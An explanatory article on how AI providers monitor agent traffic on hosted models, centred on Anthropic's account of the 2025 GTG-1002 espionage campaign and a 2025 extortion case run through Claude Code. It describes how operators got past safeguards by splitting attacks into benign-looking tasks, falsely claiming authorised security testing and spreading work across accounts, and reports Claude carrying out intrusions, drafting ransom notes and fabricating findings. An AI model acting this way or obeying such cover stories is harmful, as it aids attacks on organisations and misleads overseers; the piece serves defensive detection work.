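# How AI providers detect autonomous agents misusing their hosted models

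## What a provider sees when an agent runs on its API

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run large language models on their own or rented servers and sell access to them. Customers reach the models through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's software send text to the model and get text back. A hosted model, or closed model, is one that people can use only through its provider, because the company does not release the weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see any of that use.

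Every call to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can log the call, tie it to an account and close the account. This includes calls from AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps with little human steering. Most agents do ordinary work, especially software development, but some are used for harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) lists intrusions, scams and influence operations among the purposes for which people have deployed agents. It also notes that even sophisticated operators often rent their model from a provider, because the most capable models are there. A provider looking for such operations sees only its own side of the traffic, and so only part of what an agent does.

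### The agent loop, step by step

A model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffolding, turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer. The harness first sends the model one request containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the working folder, and the user's message. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and specifies its input, such as a command to run. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the earlier input, and sends a new request. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

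Suppose a developer types one sentence, asking the agent to repair a failing test in a calendar program. A short run might go like this:

| Request | What the harness adds to the input | What the model returns | What happens on the developer's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool list, working folder, the developer's sentence | A call to run the tests | The tests run and one fails |
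| 2 | The call and the error message | A call to open the file with the date function | The harness reads the file |
| 3 | The call and the text of the file | A call to change one line | The harness edits the file |
| 4 | The call and a confirmation of the edit | A call to run the tests again | All tests pass |
| 5 | The call and the passing result | A message explaining the repair | The loop ends |

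The developer's one sentence led to five requests to the provider. Bolin counts the exchange as a single turn and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

Chocron and colleagues assume that a provider logs the input, output, time, account and session identifier of each request. A session is the series of requests that belong to one conversation or task. In the example, the first log entry contains the developer's sentence and the list of tools. The second adds the error message, the third the program's source code, the fourth the confirmed edit and the fifth the evidence that the repair worked. The provider received the code from the harness and never opened the developer's disk itself.

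The entries also overlap heavily. Codex does not rely on OpenAI's servers to keep track of the conversation, so each request repeats the whole history. If every step adds about the same amount of text, *k*, then *n* requests carry *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 in total. The five requests above carry 15*k*, and a hundred would carry 5,050*k*. Because of this repetition, an investigator can find nearly the whole task in the last request of a short session. Long sessions are harder to reconstruct because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, so later requests lack the original wording.

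### Content, metadata and account data

Content is the text itself: prompts, tool results and outputs. In the calendar example it includes the program's source code and the error message.

Metadata covers when requests arrive, how many there are, how long they are, which network address they come from and which client software sent them, but not their text. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses metadata in GuardDuty, a service that monitors customers' cloud accounts for intruders. According to AWS's documentation, GuardDuty builds a baseline of normal model use from the API called, the model, the source address, the organisation that runs that network, and the "user agent", a line of text in which client software gives its name.

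Account data describes the customer and includes their name, organisation, payment details and past dealings with support. OpenAI groups account data and metadata as "system data", separate from "customer content". The distinction matters because the privacy arrangements OpenAI offers to approved customers keep content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Those logs can contain the outputs of classifiers, which are automated systems that score requests for signs of prohibited use. OpenAI counts these scores as metadata even though they can come only from processing the content, so the two categories are not fully separate.

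A provider can't fully trust the prompts, client names or account details it sees. A user can write anything in a prompt, including a false claim to be running an authorised security test. Client software reports its own name and can give another program's name instead. The payment card and identity behind an account may be stolen.

### What stays hidden

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the workflow of a typical application into eight stages, from the user's first prompt to the delivery of the answer. Only three involve an exchange with the model: the client sends the assembled prompt, the model returns a plan with tool calls, and later the model returns a final response. Tool lookup, tool execution and delivery all happen on the customer's side. Chocron and colleagues draw the same boundary, writing that a provider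 does not observe the agent's tools, its execution environment, its actions in the world, or what the operator's software does to a text before sending it.

In the calendar example, the provider does not have the harness's code, so it may not be able to tell whether the developer must approve each edit. It also does not learn of an action unless the harness reports the result. If a separate script publishes the repaired program a minute after the loop ends, that step does not appear in any request.

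A provider also cannot see what other models are doing in the same task. Bolin notes that Codex can be configured to send its requests to any compatible service. An operator can run part of a job on one company's model and the rest on another's. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, together with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Neither company's traffic would have contained the whole operation.

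A provider often has to guess what happens after an output leaves its systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and had Claude, Anthropic's model, score each for risk and for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Some of the riskiest groups of calls planted hidden code to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, which are staged tests of a model or a defence, but it could not confirm this from the traffic. It also could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. An agent that seems to run unsupervised may have a person checking its work later.

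### How the view changes with the route

How much of this a provider can recover depends on how the requests arrive, and it sees the most when they come from its own harness. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code attaches a session identifier to each request, so anyone handling the traffic can group requests by session without reading them. This link let Anthropic's researchers follow whole workflows. Anthropic's *Data usage* adds that, by default, the program also reports operational figures such as speed and patterns of use, but not code or file paths, and that users can turn this reporting off. When customers run Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud, the agent works in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and all its outbound traffic goes through a proxy that keeps an audit log. The company can then observe network activity directly instead of relying on the harness's report.

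A provider can also build signals into its own harness, though this can reduce users' trust. In mid-2026 an independent developer found that Claude Code was altering a line about the date in a way ordinary readers could not see. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) explains that the alteration depended on the user's time zone and the address to which the program sent its requests. An Anthropic employee told users that the company had launched it in March as an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, the use of a model's outputs to train a rival. Anthropic removed it after the discovery. A critic quoted in The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* called it a fundamental violation of trust and argued that skilled attackers could easily get round it.

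When someone else wrote the harness, the provider still receives the content but loses much of the structure. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link independent API requests into sessions, so its study scored tool calls one at a time. The history repeated in successive requests can help link them, but a system that divides a task among several agents produces several histories. Requests can also misidentify the harness. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, sent headers that made its requests look like Claude Code's. Providers can regain some of the structure by hosting the session themselves. For example, OpenAI's Agents API stores the state of an agent's work on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes it.

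When a model is sold through a cloud reseller, its maker can have almost no role in monitoring how it is used. Amazon Bedrock sells access to models from many companies and runs them in accounts that, according to AWS's *Data protection*, the makers cannot enter. AWS does the monitoring. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS may ask the account holder about suspected violations and may suspend access if the answers are unsatisfactory or the holder doesn't reply. The arrangement for one model, Claude Fable 5, changed within a few months. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers who wanted the model had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts and outputs for a limited time and may review them, and Anthropic does not receive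 them.

If Anthropic's investigators find a harmful operation in their direct traffic, they cannot search the prompts on Bedrock for the rest of it. It is less clear whether they receive any data other than prompts and outputs. An older version of AWS's abuse-detection page said that AWS might share classifier metrics with model makers; the current version rules out sharing inputs and outputs and does not mention metrics. Claude requests made through Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, run on Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's data-usage page. Even when the model runs on Bedrock, Claude Code sends a site's hostname to Anthropic for a safety check before fetching a web page, unless the user has disabled the check.

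The last case is a business that builds a product on a model and serves thousands of people through one API key, the secret code that identifies its account. The provider can see the full content of requests and has detailed records on the business, but one person's misuse is mixed in with everyone else's requests. To help tell users apart, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that businesses attach an optional "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled form of the end user's name or email address. Anthropic has an optional field for the same purpose. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how intermediaries that route requests to several providers can pass such labels on.

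The label lets a provider tell that two requests came from the same person without learning who that person is. This depends on the business assigning labels honestly and consistently. Businesses have a reason to do so. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that if an organisation sends no identifiers, suspicious activity can lead to the whole organisation losing access to certain models, whereas with identifiers OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned. OpenRouter's *User tracking* similarly warns its customers that requests without a user label share a single identity, so a block triggered by one person can affect the entire account.

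### Automated, harmful, or outside the declared use

Whatever the route, a provider looking at traffic has to establish whether a program or a person is driving the model, whether the work is harmful, and whether the use matches what the account holder declared by accepting a plan's terms or applying for special access. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others.

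A provider can't infer much about harm from automation alone. In Anthropic's sample, agents that made routine checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. The scores are Claude's own estimates, and Anthropic treats them as useful only for comparison, but the gap between autonomy and risk is wide. Experienced users also commonly let agents act without approval. In Claude Code, new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so a user who doesn't approve each action may still be watching.

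Automated traffic can also break a provider's rules without being harmful. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked OpenCode and similar harnesses, which were used mostly for ordinary programming, from running on its flat-rate subscriptions. Anthropic objected that the tools produced errors it could not diagnose, but many developers suspected that the real issue was the cost of agents that ran all night for a fixed monthly fee. Its abuse filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company began reversing those bans. By May, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), Anthropic was again allowing outside agent tools on paid plans, under a separate credit, though the danger of this kind of use had not changed.

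In security testing, by contrast, legitimate use can look harmful. A consultant hired to probe a company's network may send much the same requests as an intruder, and OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may sometimes flag lawful research. To address this, it runs a reviewed programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which approval applies to a particular person or service, project, model and product. The programme does not set the limits of the test. OpenAI can check that a request comes from the approved project, but it relies on the customer to compare each sensitive action with the agreed scope and to keep the agent away from everyone else's systems.

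## The 2025 espionage campaign that ran Claude Code as an agent

In September 2025 Anthropic found a group of hackers using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. The hackers had told the model that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic's full account is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which it summarised in a shorter post of the same title on 13 November. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry replied that the country does not support hacking, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*.

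The group went after about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most attempts failed, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* confuses the two figures in its opening, giving 30 as the number of organisations breached. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic, which could see only the group's use of Claude.

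### How the attackers divided the work

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. An orchestrator split each operation into small technical jobs, such as looking for weaknesses in a system or checking whether a login worked, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the instance doing it did not receive the wider plan. The framework tracked progress, moved the operation from one phase to the next and combined the results of many sessions.

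The operators made the jobs look even more legitimate by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping with defensive testing.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified about the campaign at a congressional hearing in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said the attackers spread the jobs over many accounts and sent their traffic through a network that hid its origin. This scattered the evidence across accounts as well as sessions, and Claude Code's session identifiers do not connect one account to another.

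Anthropic's account leaves some doubt about what split the attacks into tasks. Anthropic describes Claude in one sentence as the orchestration system that did this, but in another it describes separate orchestration logic that managed the attack and used Claude only to carry out specific actions. If an instance of Claude planned the split, its input must have contained more of the overall plan than the other instances received, and its requests would have been the best place to look for signs of the attack.

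A typical operation began when a person entered a target. Claude surveyed the target's systems and tested them for weaknesses, often while other instances surveyed other targets. Once a person approved, it broke in, collected login details and searched for data, which it sorted by likely value to an intelligence service. It kept records throughout so that the operators could resume after a break or pass the work to colleagues. Anthropic saw signs that the group later gave other teams lasting access to the targets' systems. The group mostly used standard open-source security tools and wrote its own code to connect them.

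### How much the model did on its own

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions: from surveying a network to breaking in, from finding login details to using them, and from finding data to taking it. In its shorter post, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

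Two worked examples in the full report show how the time divided:

| Part of the operation | Claude's work | The operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and using it to get in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take |

By these figures, people supplied between about 1 and 14 percent of the working time.

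Anthropic has not explained how it calculated the 80 to 90 percent figure, and its descriptions of the figure vary. The full report gives the model's part as a share of tactical operations but the human part as a share of total effort. Graham described the figure once as a share of the campaign's tasks and once as a share of the work that people used to do. These measures can produce different percentages, and even a count of tasks depends on whether a scan of a thousand machines is one task or a thousand. A ten-minute decision to steal a database may also matter more than the hours Claude spent sorting it.

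The figure also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people first had to build the framework, which was the hardest part of the system. He also said that after surveying a target, Claude did not test it until a person had reviewed the results. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but he called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Graham gave Congress a similar estimate, which he called preliminary, of one operator managing the equivalent of a ten-person team. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), which announced the hearing, used the phrase "partially autonomous", which fits these details well.

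### The evidence in the traffic

Anthropic inferred autonomy from the pace, number and pattern of the requests. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a speed that Anthropic considers impossible for human hackers. The first version of the shorter post gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected on 14 November, the day after publication. The corrected wording agrees with the full report, which describes multiple operations per second.

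The correction lowers the rate by a factor of several hundred or more and makes it much less unusual. At two requests per second, a program sends 7,200 in an hour. Ten agents each sending one request every five seconds would reach that rate, and the group ran many instances in parallel. Nobody could type that fast, so the rate is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but much weaker evidence of how often a person read the results or chose the next step.

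Anthropic also reports that far more data went into Claude than text came out. It takes this as a sign that the model was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person to read. The imbalance fits that interpretation, but harmless agents also produce it when their harness resends the whole history with every request. Anthropic gives no figures for input or output and does not say whether it counted repeated text once or every time.

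The group's working hours, however, suggest that the operation depended heavily on its staff, since a system that needed people for only a few minutes at a time could have worked through much of the night. Klein told CyberScoop that the usage logs showed activity mostly between nine and six, with none at weekends and apparently none on one Chinese holiday. Graham also mentioned lunch breaks. Anthropic used these habits, along with the choice of targets and the network that hid the traffic, to link the group to China.

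### Detection and response

In its full report, Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security in a written statement that one of Anthropic's systems for spotting suspicious activity set off an immediate human investigation, but he did not say which one. Those systems include classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which are patterns that security analysts write to recognise known malicious material. When Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether a human or software had found the attack, Graham answered that it took both.

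Over the next ten days, the investigators worked out the extent of the operation. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations where they thought it appropriate, and coordinated with authorities. They used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data. According to Graham, Anthropic collected technical indicators of the attacks and took steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI companies.

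Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It also started work on new ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. The company already had tools for recognising harmful requests, but these measures suggest its defences had been thin against operations made up of requests that looked harmless.

### What Anthropic has not disclosed

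The November report does not give the campaign's start date, but Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity". When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, Graham cited the attackers' hidden network, their division of the attack into benign-looking pieces and the false story they told the model.

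The group may have gone undetected for more than two weeks. Before the first attack that Anthropic could confirm, the attackers had to open accounts, and they may have tested their framework or carried out attacks that Anthropic could not confirm. Some accounts may also have kept working after the first alert, because the investigators banned them one after another over ten days. Adding those ten days to the two weeks gives up to about 24 days between the first confirmed attack and the end of the investigation.

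Anthropic has not named the victims or said how many accounts were involved or how much data the group stole. It also has not said how many of the successful intrusions came before the alert, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm the detection prevented. The authorities' role is also unclear. When Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with the company, Graham offered to follow up.

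### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described another operation run through Claude Code, in which a criminal labelled GTG-2002 stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands were generally between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally more. Claude helped with the intrusions, analysed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and drafted the ransom notes. This criminal also claimed to be an authorised security tester, in an instruction file that gave Claude Code context for every interaction.

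In November Anthropic presented the espionage campaign as an escalation. It said that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the extortion case, directing operations, whereas GTG-1002 involved people much less often despite working on a larger scale. The company had described the extortion case differently in its August report, which said that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how to enter networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein as saying at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

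Going by the August description, the model had more discretion in the extortion case than in the espionage campaign, where people decided whether to break in and take data. It is clearer that the two operations were organised differently. The extortionist used Claude Code for real-time help during live intrusions, while GTG-1002 built a system that ran many instances against several targets at once and referred back to people at set points.

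Anthropic also found the two operations in different ways. Its August report indicates that investigators discovered the extortion through ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts search for misuse without waiting for an alert. They used the same method to find a separate Chinese group that had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. GTG-1002 instead triggered an automated system. After the extortion case, Anthropic had begun developing a classifier and another detection method for similar behaviour, but it has not said whether either detected GTG-1002.

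### A top risk score with ordinary techniques

Anthropic examined the group again in June 2026 as part of a study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts each actor's behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue divides an attack into 14 tactics, which are aims such as gaining access or stealing data, and lists the techniques attackers use to achieve each one. The study also gives every actor a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

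GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, compared with a median of 16 techniques per actor, but several low-risk actors used more than 30. A detector that ranked accounts by number of techniques would have placed GTG-1002 among dozens of medium-risk actors. Guru and colleagues attribute its high score to its use of an agent to link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. ATT&CK has no entry for that kind of orchestration, so counting techniques would not capture it.

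The score does not independently confirm Anthropic's account of the campaign. Anthropic designed the scale and applied it to its own findings, and Klein leads the team that investigated the group.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

The most common complaint about the November report was that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can use to check their own systems for the same intruder. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist called djnn, who objected that outsiders could verify very little of the report. The article contrasts the November report with one that the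 security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, which also described a group that Volexity believed was using language models but included indicators. Jeremy Kirk of the threat-intelligence company Intel 471 made a similar complaint in Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI*, though he accepted Anthropic's broader point that automation would help attackers.

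Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and other organisations with which it has agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. This answers the charge that no defender received anything useful, but it doesn't help outsiders check the story. BleepingComputer also asked for technical details of the attacks and received no answer, according to the copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

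Even published indicators would not have settled how autonomous the operation was. A network address can help a victim confirm an intrusion, but it cannot show whether a person or a model chose the next command. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the outputs were. She asked for prompts, code samples and failures, which could help answer those questions. Graham's testimony a month later described the decision points and the model's errors only in general terms, without samples or counts, and the 80 to 90 percent figure remains Anthropic's own estimate.

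Those errors were one of the critics' reasons for doubt, and Anthropic had reported them itself. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It listed login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The errors also complicate a provider's investigation, because false reports of success appear in the traffic beside genuine tool results, and the provider cannot check the victim's systems to see which are right. Anthropic says it validated the handful of successful intrusions but does not explain how.

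Others questioned whether the attack was new. Jonathan Allon of the security company Palo Alto Networks called it a "bog standard attack" of a kind he and his colleagues see every day. Graham conceded to Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques but said it mattered because it applied existing ones at scale. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified at the same hearing, agreed that the methods might not be new but considered using AI to coordinate them a critical development.

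Some critics suspected a commercial or political motive. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic did stand to gain from its interpretation of the case. It used the report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence, and Graham used his testimony to argue for limits on chip exports to China. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released open-weight models. These motives are good reasons to want outside evidence, but they do not show that the account is false. Anthropic also published facts that a marketing exercise might have left out, including the model's fabrications and the failure of its safeguards to stop the group at the start.

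It is also unclear why a Chinese state group would use an American company's model. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic if the country was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group could have built something in-house, where Anthropic would not have seen it. She suggested that the hackers wanted publicity to send Washington a message. Graham told Congress that the group used an American model because American models were the best available. By his account, the group also hid the origin of its traffic and spread the work over many accounts, which counts against Saade's theory because hackers who wanted publicity would have had little reason to do either.

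## Telling an automated loop from a person, and misuse from ordinary automation

Anthropic treated GTG-1002's request rate, several per second, as proof that software was driving Claude. Any provider can measure this from its logs, often without reading a prompt. Request rate is one of several signs of an agent loop, and lawful use can produce all of them.

### Signals of a loop

| Signal | What the provider measures | Why a loop differs from a person | Lawful use that looks the same |
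|---|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Requests per account or key in a given time | The harness sends a request after every tool result | A company whose staff share one key |
| Gaps between requests | Time from the end of a reply to the next request | A program does not need to read or type | A coding agent running quick file searches |
| Hours of activity | Spread of requests over the day and week | Software can run unattended | Overnight tests and system monitoring |
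| Parallel sessions | Conversations active at the same time | One program can run many instances of a model | A coding agent that gives parts of a job to helper agents |
| Ratio of input to output | Length of the text going in and coming out | Requests repeat the history, and many replies are short commands | A person asking brief questions about a long document |
| Repeated templates | Passages that recur across requests | The harness inserts the same instructions every time | Everyone who uses the same popular harness |
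| Tool-call sequences | Which tools the model calls, and in what order | The harness carries out actions and returns the results | An authorised security test |
| Client identity | The name the software reports and how it connects | Harnesses often connect differently from browsers and apps | A developer's own script |

A person who reads each reply and sends a new message every 30 seconds makes 120 requests an hour, while a program that sends two a second makes 7,200. The higher rate suggests that software is sending the requests, but it doesn't show what the software is for. A company sorting a backlog of customer emails or a team of programmers could produce the same rate. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent traffic, found that an agent makes an average of 8.8 model calls per user task. At that average, a developer who sets a new task every five minutes makes about 106 requests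 an hour, and 68 such developers sharing a key would reach 7,200. One such developer's agent would make fewer requests than the person typing by hand, so a threshold set just above human speed would miss it.

The gaps between requests can help distinguish slower loops from people, because an agent's next request often waits only for a tool to finish. *AgentServeSim* (2026) recorded a small coding agent working through standard test problems. Half of its tool runs took 0.20 seconds or less, but the slowest 1% took at least 18.6 seconds. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts the median gap near zero for agent sessions and at 2 to 5 seconds for traffic from people.

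Those agents ran without interruption, but in everyday use an agent also waits for people to approve its actions or return to their desks. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 24 hours of traffic from three deployed applications, including 35,037 sessions with a coding agent, and found that sessions spend far more time idle than working. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) compared a chat service with three services that rely more heavily on agents and found a similar median pause between calls in all four. A detector that used only this median could not have told the chat service from the others. Even in the chat service, most calls to a model came without a new message from the user.

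Hours of activity separate people from programs somewhat better. On a large production platform, *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) found that tasks started by users followed the working day, while tasks started by agents were spread more evenly. Steady traffic through the night therefore suggests an unattended program or a team in several time zones, but it is a poor indicator of harm. GTG-1002 was mostly active during office hours, and a program that checks whether a hospital's servers are running may legitimately run all night.

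Before a provider can count parallel sessions, it has to work out which requests belong together. Anthropic could not do this reliably for its public API in February 2026, but *SMetric* (2026) reconstructed sessions afterwards from two hours of traffic to a commercial coding product on Bailian, Alibaba's model platform. The requests carried no session identifier, so the researchers worked out the session and preceding request for each one, and recorded whether a person or an agent had triggered it. This is harder for a general API because thousands of customers build their own harnesses. An accurate count would also include many ordinary programmers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an industry survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments.

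The ratio of input to output depends heavily on whether the provider counts the session's history as input. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *TraceLab*, the median request from a coding agent contained about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 tokens of new input, and the model returned 214 tokens. The ratio is about 560 to 1 if the provider counts the history and about 4 to 1 if it counts only new input. Ordinary programming could therefore produce an imbalance like the one Anthropic reported for GTG-1002.

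Repeated text is just as common in lawful use. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* found that the harness's own instructions and extra calls take up a substantial part of the model's capacity, and that different sessions often make the same tool requests. A shared template therefore suggests that two accounts use the same software, which may have millions of other users. Wording that appears nowhere else is much more useful to an investigator.

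Tool results are the most direct evidence of a loop, since they normally mean that a program ran an action and returned the result, but they are also routine. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* found that 84.2% of recorded events in the coding service it examined were tool executions. In a research product, the application rather than the user issued over 89% of the model calls that the study could classify, so a person who typed one question could set off a long series of automated requests. The order of the calls can show more about their purpose, because repairing a calendar program and copying a company's database require different steps.

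Client software can report a false name, but a provider can check that name against how the software sets up its encrypted connection. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that used this method to expose bots that claimed to be web browsers but whose connections matched simple programming libraries. Different applications can share a connection pattern, so a match does not prove which program is running.

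### How much autonomy is normal

To judge whether a loop is unusual, a provider has to know how its other customers use agents. Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, which timed each turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it later fell somewhat. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. On more complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

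Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to about 10 actions by Claude on average, and sometimes to more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12, so a detector that treated long chains of actions as suspicious would tend to flag expert customers more often than novices.

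Very long turns are rare, but they may not be a much better signal of misuse. In Anthropic's worked examples of the espionage campaign, Claude worked for one to six hours around a few minutes of human review, well beyond the 99.9th percentile for a turn in Claude Code. But 400,000 sessions with four turns each contain 1.6 million turns. If one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, an investigator would have about 1,600 to examine, nearly all of them probably lawful. GTG-1002's turns might not have been among them, because the group split its work into small jobs and no single turn had to be long.

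Both studies of Claude Code also leave out the most automated use, sessions that a script starts and runs by itself. They cover only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with Claude. Anthropic describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity but has not yet developed a way to measure it.

Data from the public API are broader but less certain. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls and found that 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Involvement also fell as the work became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. A provider can therefore expect little supervision in some of the work it most needs to understand. All these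 figures come from one company and end by April 2026. If use has kept changing in the same direction, lawful agents now run for longer than these figures show.

### Restricting outside harnesses on subscriptions

In 2026 Anthropic also had a commercial reason to identify loops, because agents that ran continuously on flat-rate subscriptions cost it money. When the company blocked OpenCode and similar tools in January, its employee Thariq Shihipar said it had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", according to VentureBeat. Claude Code itself could still run in a loop. VentureBeat describes a popular plugin named after the *Simpsons* character Ralph Wiggum that fed each failure back to Claude until the code passed its tests.

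In April Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run through messaging services such as Discord and Telegram, and would later stop covering other outside harnesses. Subscribers could instead buy extra usage or pay through the API. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026).

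VentureBeat (2026) reports that some subscribers paying $20 to $200 a month used hundreds or even thousands of dollars' worth of computing beyond that. The outside tools also used caching poorly, whereas Anthropic had built Claude Code to cache efficiently. Caching saves work by reusing text the provider has already processed. A provider can measure it on its own servers, so poor caching could help it recognise a harness that sends a false name, though Cherny discussed caching only as a problem of cost and capacity. He also contributed code to improve OpenClaw's caching. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features from open-source tools and then locking those tools out.

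The separate credit for outside tools that Anthropic announced in May was part of a wider plan to divide subscription use into interactive and programmatic. Chatting in a browser or working with Claude Code in a terminal would count against the normal limits. Outside tools, automated GitHub jobs and a command that runs Claude Code without a conversation would draw on the credit. The plan classified requests by how they reached Anthropic, so a single prompt in Claude Code that led to 100 actions would still have counted as interactive use.

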